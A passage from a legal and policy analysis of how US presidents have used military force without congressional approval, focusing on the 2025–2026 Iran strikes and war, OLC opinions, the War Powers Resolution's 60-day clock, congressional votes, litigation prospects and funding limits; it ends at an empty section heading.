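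On January 14, the day after the opinion's release, Senate Republicans voted to dismiss a resolution that would have limited further attacks on Venezuela. Later lawyers can cite that vote as a sign that Congress accepted the raid, though it is weaker evidence that Congress would accept a longer campaign. Anderson thought a second wave with ground troops would raise serious doubts even under the administration's own reasoning. When Trump went to war with Iran eight weeks after the raid, Gaiser's memo was the only opinion on using force that his second administration had released.

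## Iran, 2025 and 2026: from strikes on nuclear sites to a war

In June 2025, Trump ordered a single night of strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites. Earlier opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) support much of the legal case for those strikes. In February 2026, he attacked Iran again, beginning a war. The opinions are much harder to apply to this war, which had killed 23 Americans by November and had not ended by early December.

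### One night of bombing in June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear program and military commanders on June 13, 2025, and Trump joined on June 21. US bombers dropped 30,000-pound GBU-57 bombs on the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex near Isfahan. Shortly before the attack, Lawfare had noted that only the United States had munitions that could reach the underground plant at Fordow. Just Security calls the operation the first direct US military attack on Iranian territory.

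Trump reported to Congress on June 23, citing only his constitutional powers. He wrote that the strike advanced vital national interests and helped defend Israel by eliminating Iran's nuclear program. He added that no ground troops took part and that the military planned the mission to limit casualties and the risk of escalation. These details match OLC's factors so closely that whoever drafted the report probably had the two-part test in mind.

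The strike passes that test about as easily as the 2018 attack on Syria's chemical weapons sites. Steven Engel had accepted preventing proliferation as an important national interest in his Syria opinion, and Karl Thompson had accepted helping a partner as one in 2014. The bombing lasted one night and hit three sites, and no Americans died.

The weak point is escalation risk. Iran had ballistic missiles within range of about 40,000 US troops in the region, a danger that Engel had taken seriously when he reviewed the killing of Qassem Soleimani. On June 23 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a large US air base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and killed nobody. Iran and Israel stopped fighting the next day. The operation stayed small partly because Iran responded mildly, which Trump could not have been sure of when he ordered the strike. He had also entered a war that was already eight days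 old, so assessing the strike as a one-night operation leaves out much of the risk.

### A precedent for destroying a technology program

Iran is the closest case to a precedent for using force to destroy another state's technology program. A cautious lawyer could read the Syria opinion as covering only weapons that a government had already used, but Trump attacked Iran's capacity to make a weapon in the future. Iran had never possessed a nuclear weapon, and US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that it was not building one. It did have more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

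The June 2025 strike is a limited precedent. The administration had published no OLC opinion on it when the 2026 war began, so later lawyers could cite what Trump did but not the reasoning behind it. Trump could also say that he was defending an ally at war. Finally, a long-standing treaty and several Security Council resolutions had dealt with Iran's nuclear work, and a lawyer could not assume that similar measures would exist for another technology.

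Assessments of the strike's damage differed. Trump said the bombs had obliterated the sites. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment said they had delayed Iran's program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Outsiders could not establish where all the enriched uranium was, and bombing a plant does not erase engineers' knowledge. If a country can rebuild, a president who wants to keep its program destroyed may have to attack repeatedly, a situation that OLC's opinions on ISIS and Syria had not resolved.

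On June 27 the Senate rejected, 47 to 53, Senator Tim Kaine's joint resolution directing Trump to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran. Rand Paul was the only Republican to support it, and John Fetterman the only Democrat to oppose it. OLC could cite the vote as evidence that Congress accepted the strike, but only as weak evidence. The ceasefire was three days old, so a senator could have voted no simply because the fighting had already stopped.

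### The war that began on February 28, 2026

Eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together in a campaign the Pentagon called Epic Fury. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that Trump announced "major combat operations" and that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other top officials. In his March 2 report to Congress, Trump cited threats from Iran, including its support for terrorism, but Manes (2026) notes in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* that Trump did not address why he had acted without authorization.

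By early May, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, the war had killed 13 US service members and thousands of people in Iran, and had spread to several other countries. Senator Tammy Baldwin told the Senate in November that it had cost at least $47 billion and taken 23 American lives (IANS, *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms*, 2026).

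| OLC's factor | June 2025 | War from February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | None | No large ground campaign; fought mainly from the air and at sea |
| Aims | Destroying three nuclear sites | Much broader: the first strikes killed the supreme leader and many top officials |
| Duration | One night | 38 days before the ceasefire of April 7, then a blockade and further strikes into December |
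| US casualties | None | 13 dead and hundreds injured by early May; 23 dead by November |
| Retaliation | One missile attack on a base in Qatar, with no deaths | Attacks across the region, with reported damage to most US sites there |

### Whether any reading keeps it short of war

A defense of the war would have to begin with what Trump could expect when he gave the order, because that is what OLC considers. According to a Democratic aide quoted in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026), Trump had said the war would last only four to six weeks. The heaviest fighting did stop after 38 days, about half the length of the Kosovo air campaign. T. Elliot Gaiser's Venezuela opinion also helps the defense, because it uses Vietnam as a comparison, and the losses in Iran are small by that standard.

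Kosovo is a poor match in other respects. No American died in combat there, and Yugoslavia could not bombard US bases across a region. Caroline Krass wrote in 2011 that war means "prolonged and substantial military engagements," typically with significant risk to US personnel, and the Iran conflict fits that description. It also fits Engel's more demanding phrase, "a sustained, full-scale conflict with another Nation," because the bombing went on for weeks and targeted the state's leaders and armed forces.

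The escalation factor counts even more heavily against the president. Killing its ruler gave Iran far more reason to retaliate than killing one general had in 2020. Officials may have advised Trump that Iran would hold back, but the administration has published no such forecast.

Whatever Trump could reasonably have expected in February, he knew much more when he ordered new strikes in July, after the ceasefire broke down. By then, Americans had died, there had been attacks across the region, and a dispute had arisen over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A new order requires a new forecast, and an estimate of four to six weeks was no longer believable.

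A lawyer making a bolder argument could cite the Korean War as a precedent, as OLC has. Just Security calls the Iran war the most significant US military action without congressional authorization since Korea. If Korea was lawful, Iran probably is too, but then almost nothing would count as a war that needs Congress's approval. Krass had named Korea among the "major, prolonged conflicts" for which that approval matters most.

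The war as a whole exceeds OLC's threshold on any fair reading of "nature, scope, and duration." Under OLC's test, a lawyer could justify fighting it without congressional approval only by dividing it into smaller operations or by setting the threshold aside on grounds of self-defense. Anderson notes that OLC has sometimes suggested that limits set by Congress may not apply when a president is defending the nation. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Republican, made a political version of the self-defense argument in November, when he called Iran "a war of necessity." But Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarizes remarks by Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, who said officials declined to substantiate any imminent Iranian threat.

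### The legal reasoning the administration published

OLC had not published an opinion on the war by June 7, 2026. On that day 38 Democratic senators asked Trump to release any OLC opinion that justified starting the war without Congress or declaring the hostilities over (Senator Kelly's office, 2026). In mid-July Just Security still wrote only that the administration "seems to be relying on" a particular theory, which suggests that the administration had not publicly answered the request. The only OLC opinion on Iran known to be public is the redacted memo on Soleimani.

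On April 21, the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser released a memorandum titled *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which treats the war as part of an armed conflict with Iran that was already under way. This argument is useful under international law because a state already in a conflict does not need a new justification for each attack.

The same argument, that the conflict never stopped, causes problems under US domestic law. The Constitution does not let a president start a war and then cite it as his authority to continue it. If the conflict goes back to the June 2025 strikes or earlier, the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit would arguably have expired before Epic Fury began. The administration could answer, as Harold Koh did about Libya, that "armed conflict" and "hostilities" belong to different bodies of law. But it would then be describing the conflict to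 foreign governments as continuous and to Congress as repeatedly stopping.

The senators noticed that the memorandum created a more immediate problem for Trump, who told Congress ten days later that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities. To explain why the conflict was continuing, the Legal Adviser had to describe how a conflict ends. According to their letter, he wrote that the assessment must be "fact-based" and consider both what the parties do and what they intend. A ceasefire or peace talks would not be enough. The parties would need a credible intention to stop for good, and could not be planning or threatening to attack again if diplomacy failed.

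### The letter of May 1

Because Trump had reported the war on March 2, the 60-day clock ran out on May 1. Congress had not authorized the war, and by then the Senate had rejected six joint resolutions to limit it, as Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026) reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth previewed the administration's position at a Senate hearing on April 30, testifying that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire."

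Trump wrote in a letter the next day that he had extended the two-week ceasefire he ordered on April 7, and that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since then. He concluded that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated." In the same letter he called the threat from Iran "significant," as PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* points out.

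In the letter, Trump gave a start date for the hostilities. Presidents usually avoid admitting that they have sent forces into hostilities, so that they can later deny that the 60-day clock ever started. Trump's admission makes it very difficult for his lawyers to claim that the bombing was never hostilities, as Koh did about Libya and as the administration had done about the boat strikes.

Trump also told reporters that day he did not think the War Powers Resolution was constitutional, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*. He did not make that claim in the letter. OLC had accepted the 60-day limit in 1980, and in 1993 it wrote that the limit would be constitutional "in most circumstances." By claiming to have complied, Trump avoided asking OLC to reverse itself.

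If the fighting had really ended on April 7, the president would have had a good argument that he met the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, because he would have stopped after 38 days.

### Evidence that the hostilities continued

Critics answered with a list of what US forces had done since the ceasefire:

- On April 13 the Navy began blockading Iran's ports.
- On April 19 a destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged cargo ship and disabled it. Marines then boarded from helicopters and seized the ship, and US forces held its crew until May 3.
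- On May 4 the Navy began Project Freedom, an effort to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six Iranian speedboats that day.
- On May 5 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

Only the first two events came before the letter. On April 19 the Americans did the shooting. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson 2026) places the ten or more Iranian attacks in the first two days of Project Freedom. Trump's sentence about an "exchange of fire" may therefore have been literally true on May 1, but it was untrue three days later.

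Anderson thinks the sentence is irrelevant because the 60-day clock also covers situations in which hostilities are imminent, which the executive branch defined in 1975 as those with a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. Ships enforcing a blockade off the coast of a country they had been bombing a few weeks earlier plainly faced that risk. The 38 senators also argued from the text that when the time runs out, the president must terminate "any use" of the forces he sent into hostilities, which is broader than halting the bombing.

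The blockade is the critics' best evidence. In the *Prize Cases*, the Supreme Court treated President Lincoln's proclamation of a blockade as conclusive evidence "that a state of war exist[s]." During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, OLC wrote that "a blockade is a belligerent act," and President John F. Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine" instead. On May 14, two weeks after Trump's letter, the admiral commanding US forces in the Middle East told senators that the armed conflict continued because of the blockade.

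Administration officials gave a different account of Project Freedom. Hegseth called it "separate and distinct" from Epic Fury, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US forces would not shoot unless shot at first. Their argument goes back to OLC's 1980 opinion. Under this argument, the president has not "introduced" US forces into hostilities if they are doing something lawful, such as sailing through international waters, and defend themselves when attacked. The Biden administration had used the same argument for its operations against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

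The theory makes sense for a warship that comes under fire on an ordinary voyage. It fits Project Freedom less well, because the president sent warships into a strait that Iran was fighting to control, during a war he had started. It does not apply to the blockade at all, since the Navy was there to stop ships from Iran and other countries by force. Trump suspended Project Freedom on May 6 at the request of foreign diplomats, but the United States and Iran kept exchanging fire. In late June, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*, they agreed to stop "tit-for-tat attacks," almost two months after Trump had declared the hostilities over.

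Trump undercut the letter on the day he sent it. At an event in Florida he said, "We're in a war," and indicated that he had been advised to say "military operation" to avoid legal problems. A president's offhand remarks do not determine what a statute means, but his description of the conflict was closer to the facts than the letter's.

### A new clock for each round of fighting

The claim that the hostilities had ended could also be used to justify resuming them. Under the theory, which Anderson calls "intermittent hostilities," the 60-day clock ends when a round of fighting ends, and a later round requires a new report and starts a new clock. Finucane calls the practice "salami slicing."

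President Ronald Reagan's administration developed the theory in earlier fighting with Iran. In 1987 and 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the US Navy escorted oil tankers through the Persian Gulf and repeatedly clashed with Iranian forces. Reagan reported the clashes to Congress as separate incidents, and sometimes added that he considered the matter closed. The fighting lasted at least ten months, but no incident, counted separately, lasted close to 60 days.

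The government had treated those clashes as separate incidents when counting days, but later took the opposite position in court. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over attacks on its oil platforms during the clashes. US lawyers argued that, in deciding whether the American response was proportionate, the judges should consider the "recurring pattern of attacks" and not just the most recent Iranian attack.

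Later presidents copied the method. Obama filed repeated reports in the first weeks of the campaign against ISIS, before his lawyers began relying on the 2001 AUMF. Biden did the same between October 2023 and January 2024, when US forces repeatedly struck Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

Anderson sees a difference between those cases and 2026. Earlier administrations generally used the theory for actions they could plausibly present as independent, without a clear expectation of more to come. In April and May 2026, Trump was threatening to resume the war at any moment. Earlier administrations also filed a new report after each incident, as the theory requires. Trump apparently filed none for the blockade, the seizure of the cargo ship or Project Freedom, although a reporting rule that Congress added in 2023 covers even defensive fighting. If these were separate operations, he had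 to report them to Congress, and if they were part of the war that began on February 28, the first clock was still running.

The theory was fully tested in July. Trump had signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on June 17, but he then accused Iran of breaking it by attacking commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and ordered new strikes on July 7. In a letter dated July 10, he notified Congress that hostilities had resumed. According to Zengerle, the administration regards that letter as starting a new 60-day period. Roll Call reports that Trump called the strikes "defensive" and "limited" in the letter, and that on the same day he declared on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER." By July 13 he was reinstating the blockade.

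The case for a new clock was stronger in July than it would have been in May, because the two governments had signed an agreement and the word "reinstating" implies that the blockade had lapsed. But they had been trading attacks until late June, and the new strikes concerned the same strait and the same unfinished war. Under the State Department's own test, a pause does not end a conflict if both sides are ready to resume fighting.

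Even if the theory is right, it gave Trump only until September 7, 60 days after the report on the July 7 strikes was due on July 9. Congress did not authorize the war by then, yet the two sides have continued to exchange strikes. A lawyer could claim another reset after each lull, or argue that occasional strikes are too minor to count. Either argument would let a president continue a war indefinitely as long as he pauses every few weeks.

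Anderson finds problems with each of the other arguments the administration could fall back on. It could repeat Obama's claim that low-risk air strikes are not hostilities, but the scale of the war makes that hard to accept. It could stretch the 2001 AUMF to cover Iran because of Iran's past dealings with some al-Qaeda members, a theory that Trump's first administration raised but did not use even for the Soleimani strike. Or it could claim that Congress cannot limit a president who faces an existential nuclear threat. An OLC opinion from George W. Bush's presidency implied something similar about Iraq, and OLC has never formally withdrawn it.

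### What Congress voted on

At first, members of Congress who opposed the war relied on concurrent resolutions in the House and mostly on joint resolutions in the Senate. House rules let them force a vote over the leadership's objections only on concurrent resolutions. One of these failed on a tie in the House in May. In the Senate, seven joint resolutions had failed before May 19, when senators voted 50 to 47 to bring S.J.Res. 185 out of committee.

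These are the main floor votes since then, from the congressional roll calls that IANS cites and from news reports including CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026):

| Measure | Type | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.Con.Res. 86 | Concurrent | Passed June 3, 215 to 208 | Passed June 23, 50 to 48 |
| Senator Chris Van Hollen's resolution | Joint | No vote | Rejected July 23, 47 to 49 |
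| H.Con.Res. 89 | Concurrent | Passed July 23, 214 to 208 | Rejected September 24, 49 to 50 |
| H.Con.Res. 93 | Concurrent | Passed September 15, 220 to 204 | Rejected November 19, 48 to 51 |

Both houses have agreed on one measure, H.Con.Res. 86, which most lawyers think cannot bind the president. Congress has not sent Trump a joint resolution on the 2026 war to sign or veto.

Trump accused those who voted for H.Con.Res. 86 of giving "comfort" to Iran and making his job "more difficult." He did not withdraw US forces, and he resumed bombing two weeks after the Senate vote. The termination theory also helped him here, because under that theory there were no hostilities in June for the resolution to stop. If the July strikes began new hostilities, a lawyer could also argue that Congress had not yet voted on them.

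The resolution directs the president to remove forces from hostilities against Iran but exempts those needed to defend the United States or an ally or partner "from imminent attack." Trump could claim that the exception covered the July strikes by calling them defensive. That claim is weak for strikes that responded to attacks on commercial shipping, and the exception requires him to respect the 60-day limit.

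Critics of the war think the June vote changed the president's legal position even without the force of law. They rely on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson sorted presidential power into three situations:

1. If Congress has authorized what the president does, his power is at its greatest.
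2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president may act on his own powers in a "zone of twilight," where Congress's silence can help him.
3. If the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb," and he has only what remains of his own authority after subtracting Congress's.

OLC's theory of acquiescence belongs in what Justice Jackson called the "twilight zone," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. Just Security argues that H.Con.Res. 86 moved the Iran war to the "lowest ebb" of presidential power, where a president acts against the will of Congress, because both houses had expressed their will. The argument is persuasive for June. Jackson wrote of Congress's "implied will," which does not require a statute, and executive branch lawyers have cited nonbinding resolutions that supported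 a president.

The later votes make it harder to tell what Congress wanted. After the bombing resumed, the Senate refused three times to tell Trump to stop. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, argued in July that forcing a withdrawal during the fighting would be "a huge blow to American credibility." Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September resolution, opposed the November one. An OLC lawyer could argue that Congress objected once, during a lull, and declined to object again after the bombing resumed.

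Still, Congress does not authorize a war by failing to pass a resolution to end it. The House has voted three times to stop the war, and neither chamber has voted to authorize it. This record falls well short of the unbroken and unquestioned practice that Justice Frankfurter described, so it would be a poor precedent for a later president.

### Who could take the war to court

In early May, only Democratic members of Congress were reportedly considering a lawsuit over the 60-day limit. Courts had dismissed earlier suits of this kind without ruling on the merits, sometimes calling the dispute a political question for Congress and the president to settle. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), however, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a president's conduct violates a statute, even in foreign affairs. Several lower courts had suggested that they might intervene if Congress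 and the president reached a real impasse, and H.Con.Res. 86 is better evidence of one than any court has had before.

Finding someone with standing to sue is harder. Under *Raines v. Byrd*, individual legislators generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. At a Brookings session in late May, Anderson, Finucane and Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, agreed that service members ordered into the war would have the strongest claim to standing, because courts let soldiers facing deployment bring such suits during the Vietnam War. Congress as an institution might also have standing, and Anderson suggested that the two houses authorize a lawsuit by concurrent resolution.

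The blockade could also bring the issue before a court. The *Prize Cases* reached the Supreme Court because the owners of captured ships contested their seizure. Finucane thought a similar challenge could arise if the United States asked a court to approve keeping an Iranian vessel, or held its crew where US courts have jurisdiction. He noted that the government had so far avoided both.

### Early December 2026

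Trump told CNN on November 8 that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). By December 1 he had stopped looking for a deal, saying "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026). Iranian officials said the same day that they had "clear, specific" plans to break the blockade. On December 5, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described a war with "no end in sight." The two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

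Control over funding is the most promising tool left to the war's opponents. In the summer, senators blocked a floor vote on the annual defense authorization bill, and the administration asked for extra war funding, which would need 60 votes in the Senate. Federal funding runs out on December 11. House Democrats Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari have said they will oppose any spending package that does not bar offensive operations in Iran. Kaine has promised that after Democrats take control of both houses in January, they will explore "every possible additional tool" to end the war.

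## What the cases share, where they differ, and what could check a president

In each of these seven cases, a president used force without a new vote in Congress:

| Case | Claimed authority | Interests | Forces | Duration | Escalation | 60-day clock | OLC opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | Article II | Regional stability; Security Council's credibility | Aircraft and missiles | About seven months | Mainly a danger of ground troops | Not "hostilities" | Dated April 1, 2011; public |
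| ISIS, from 2014 | Article II for a month, then the 2001 and 2002 AUMFs | Helping Iraq; protecting Americans; averting humanitarian disaster | Aircraft, later ground forces too | Years | Low, given narrow aims and no ground troops (first month only) | Congress had already authorized the campaign | First month only; dated December 30, 2014; still unpublished in May 2018 |
| Syria, April 2018 | Article II | Regional stability; humanitarian relief; deterring chemical weapons | 105 missiles, with Britain and France | One night | Discussed at length; officials thought it unlikely | Not reached | Dated May 31, 2018; public |
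| Iran, June 2025 | Article II | Ending Iran's nuclear program; defending Israel | Bombers and a submarine | One night | A brief assurance to Congress | Not reached | None known to be public |
| Boat strikes, from September 2025 | Article II | Not fully public; officials cite an armed conflict with drug cartels | Mostly drones | 15 months so far | Not addressed in public | Not "hostilities," because US forces face no danger | Dated September 5, 2025; secret |
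| Venezuela, January 2026 | Article II | Arresting Maduro; regional stability; protecting civilians | About 150 aircraft and 200 ground troops | One night | Officials had no plan for a larger war | Not reached | Dated December 23, 2025; redacted copy released January 13, 2026 |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Article II | Threats from Iran, including terrorism | Air and naval forces; a blockade | Nine months so far, with pauses | No published forecast | Hostilities ended in April and new ones began in July | None known to be public |

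None of these operations responded to a sudden attack on US territory, which nearly everyone agrees a president can do without Congress. Three ended within a night, so nobody had to take a position on the 60-day clock. The other four lasted more than 60 days, and the executive branch gave a different reason each time for continuing. Congress could therefore rule out one of these reasons and still leave the other three available.

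The published reasoning is least detailed for the case with the highest stakes. OLC's most careful discussion of escalation concerned missiles that all landed within a minute or two. The administration has released nothing comparable on a war that had killed 23 Americans by November 2026.

### How approvals build on one another

Two days after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Jack Goldsmith, a former head of OLC, wrote that "each opinion takes presidential unilateralism to a new place." He argued in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, published in Executive Functions, that the opinions are too broad and too heavily qualified to constrain a president who relies on aircraft and missiles.

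Part of the explanation is that OLC's approvals are more likely than its objections to leave a record. When OLC approves a plan, it often writes an opinion that later lawyers can cite. When its lawyers object, officials are likely to drop or redesign the plan, and OLC may publish nothing. Later lawyers therefore find mostly approvals in the file, however often the office refused.

Opinions also outlast the circumstances that produced them. In 2002 OLC advised that the president could attack Iraq on his own authority to destroy its weapons of mass destruction or change its government, if he judged that this would protect US interests. In 2021 Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, Obama's former White House counsel, asked OLC to withdraw the opinion, calling it "extreme" and "indefensible." They pointed out that Congress had already authorized force against Iraq when OLC wrote it, so the president did not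 need the claim, and that OLC had never relied on it since. OLC left the opinion in place, and in 2025 Goldsmith found it "depressingly on point" for Iran.

The lack of fixed thresholds matters more as the list of precedents grows, because a lawyer can pick a different precedent for each factor. For example, a plan to land 20,000 troops in a country and bomb it for 78 days would match the 1994 plan for Haiti in troops and the 1999 campaign over Kosovo in days of bombing, but no published opinion has approved anything like the two together. Under this method, a new approval can raise the limit for a factor but never lower it. T. Elliot Gaiser came close to using this method in his Venezuela opinion.

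The White House controls much of what OLC considers. In 2014 it asked only about the first month of the ISIS campaign, so Karl Thompson did not assess the whole campaign. In 2025 officials told Gaiser that they had no plan for a larger war, and he relied on that. These practices have innocent explanations, since OLC has no intelligence service of its own and good lawyers avoid hypothetical questions, but they let the White House choose the question and supply the facts.

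A president whose plan fails the two-part test may still be able to justify it as self-defense. Goldsmith notes that OLC has suggested its limit on "war" does not apply when the president is defending US citizens. Executive branch lawyers define self-defense broadly enough to include protecting deployed troops and partner forces, and using force before an attack happens. Goldsmith concluded in 2023 that this theory could justify almost any force a president might think prudent in the Middle East.

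### Obama's request over Syria, and the missing refusals

The best evidence that presidents do feel bound comes from 2013. On August 21 a sarin attack killed many civilians in the Damascus suburbs, and Obama prepared to strike the Syrian government. On August 29 the British House of Commons voted against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress first. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 10 to 7 for a limited authorization. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, Obama asked Congress to wait, and neither chamber held a floor vote.

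Law probably influenced Obama's decision to ask Congress. His lawyers had urged him in their secret memo to consider doing so, and he lacked a Security Council resolution like the one that had supported the Libya opinion. But he insisted that he did not need a vote, and politics explains the request at least as well. His closest ally had just dropped out, and he would have borne the blame alone if the strikes went badly.

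Obama's 2013 request for congressional approval to strike Syria also created no rule for later presidents. Trump struck the Syrian government over chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018 without such approval. If Congress had voted no in 2013, Steven Engel would have found it harder to ignore the episode in his 2018 opinion on the Syria strikes.

Known refusals by OLC are few, and none of them held:

- In 1980 it told the FBI not to seize fugitives abroad without the host country's consent. It reversed itself nine years later.
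- In 2011 its acting chief thought the 60-day clock applied to Libya. Obama adopted a different view.
- In 2025 Gaiser did not think that Maduro's conduct toward US forces justified attacking Venezuela. He approved the raid on other grounds.

No published opinion that applies the two-part test has concluded that a president needed congressional approval. Unpublished refusals may have stopped or shrunk operations that the public never heard about. Presidents' preference for aircraft over ground troops is consistent with such legal influence, but the desire to save American lives would be enough to explain it.

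Defenders of OLC can reply that flexible standards suit emergencies. A fixed limit of ten days or 500 troops might forbid a rescue that took longer than planned but permit a reckless strike on a nuclear power. The founding generation also accepted some flexibility. Under the Articles of Confederation, a state could go to war without Congress's consent if the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay," as Ruhl (2026) recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*. James Madison later persuaded the Constitutional Convention to give Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it, so that presidents could repel sudden attacks.

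That older standard was strict about when a president could act alone but flexible about how, while OLC's test is flexible about both. Benghazi in 2011 and Mount Sinjar in 2014 were emergencies. But the government spent weeks preparing the Venezuela raid and has been attacking boats for 15 months, so a need for speed does not explain why Congress had no vote.

### Why courts stay out

Ruhl finds that most court cases about the power to declare war came either before 1866, when courts engaged with the question, or after 1945, when they retreated from it. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), for example, the Supreme Court held that a navy captain who seized a ship on the president's orders had violated the statute in which Congress authorized such seizures.

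Modern plaintiffs face two obstacles. To have standing, they must show a concrete injury of their own that a court can remedy. Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the other branches or that judges have no workable standard for resolving.

In *Campbell v. Clinton*, Tom Campbell of California and 30 other members of Congress sued over the Kosovo air campaign. Silberman (2000), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that they lacked standing because the injury they claimed was to Congress as a whole, and Congress could still have ordered President Clinton to stop or refused to fund the campaign.

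Two of the three judges disagreed about whether anyone else could have brought the case. Silberman wrote separately in *Campbell, Tom v. Clinton, William J* that "no one is able to bring this challenge," because courts lack manageable standards for deciding it. Judge David Tatel answered in another separate opinion that the court could have decided whether Clinton exceeded his authority if plaintiffs with standing had sued.

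If Silberman is right, vague standards protect a president both by making OLC's test easy to pass and by giving judges nothing firm to apply. His argument is weaker for the 60-day limit, which gives judges a specific number. At the Brookings session in May 2026, Tess Bridgeman pointed out that Trump himself had told Congress that hostilities with Iran began on February 28. A court could accept that date without defining "hostilities."

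Soldiers are the most promising individual plaintiffs, but their suits can also fail. In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a suit by Captain Nathan Smith, an army intelligence officer in Kuwait who supported the campaign against ISIS and called it a "good war." He sued because he had sworn to defend the Constitution and doubted that Congress had approved the fighting. The court held that doubt about a war's legality is not a concrete injury. It noted that Smith had not complained of physical danger, forced participation or a violated conscience, and it left open whether a soldier who did would have standing. It also dismissed his claims as political questions. A soldier who objects to the Iran war and has orders to deploy would avoid Smith's problem with standing, but would still face the political question doctrine.

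A different kind of plaintiff sued in September 2026, when NIAC Action, an advocacy group that favors diplomacy with Iran, asked a court on behalf of Iranian Americans to declare the war unconstitutional, according to Hurowitz's *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War* (2026). The group will need to show an injury more specific than opposition to the war.

A lawsuit by a whole house of Congress would avoid the objection in *Campbell*, because the institution would be the plaintiff. In July 2026 Representatives John Larson and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, introduced a resolution to make the House sue Trump, according to *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court* (Office of Rep. John Larson, 2026). Anderson notes that the Supreme Court has suggested a chamber may have standing where its members do not, and that lower courts have recently heard similar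 suits. A vote to sue would also be good evidence of a "constitutional impasse," which Justice Lewis Powell thought courts should wait for in *Goldwater v. Carter*. A president cannot veto a lawsuit, and Democrats will have the votes to authorize one when they take over the House in January.

A judge could still call the dispute a political question, or the war could end before the appeals do. The choice of claim matters too. Meeks wants the courts to decide whether the concurrent resolution that Congress passed in June is binding. He could lose under *INS v. Chadha*, and a provision whose validity is now only in doubt would then have no legal force. A suit over the missed 60-day deadline is safer, because the deadline is an ordinary statutory duty and doesn't depend on a concurrent resolution.

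### How Congress's tools work

Congress's most powerful tool is refusing money, because either house can refuse to pass a funding bill, and a president cannot veto a bill that Congress has not passed. Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War* argues that the administration cannot fight Iran indefinitely without new appropriations. House Republicans have adopted a $95 billion package for the war and Trump's other priorities, according to PBS's *Some House Republicans defect to again pass resolution*.

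Congress's control of funding works slowly as a check. Obama paid for the Libya campaign out of the existing defense budget, and a one-night strike is over before Congress is asked to pay for it. Opponents of a war who vote to fund it can also help the president claim that Congress approved it. Katherine Ebright of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Talking Points Memo for *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump's Iran War* that past presidents have cited military spending bills as approval, and that the Supreme Court has never settled whether they count. Participants in the Brookings session suggested that Congress state in each such bill that it does not intend to authorize hostilities.

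A restriction on a particular operation has the force of law, and OLC concedes that one may override the president's power to act alone. In the 1990s, Congress approved the use of troops in Somalia for defined purposes but allowed money to be spent on the operation only for a limited time. The main obstacle is the veto, which Congress can get around by putting the restriction into a bill the president needs. Anderson gives the example of Yemen. Opponents of US involvement there could not override Trump's veto in 2019, but they later put limits on certain activities into the annual defense bills, and he accepted the limits to get the rest of the bills. Presidents have sometimes signed such laws while claiming in a written statement that they keep some constitutional authority to act anyway.

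Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley are trying the same approach on Iran. Their amendment to the government funding bill due on December 11 would bar the Pentagon from paying for any use of force against Iran until Congress authorizes it. It exempts defense against an attack, intelligence work, noncombat support for allies and evacuating Americans. According to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), the amendment defines force broadly enough to cover everything the US military does against Iran, including blockades. Because this definition doesn't use the word "hostilities", it avoids three of the four arguments that presidents have used against the clock. The exception for defense leaves an obvious gap, since Trump described his July strikes as defensive.

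### Reform bills and the objections to them

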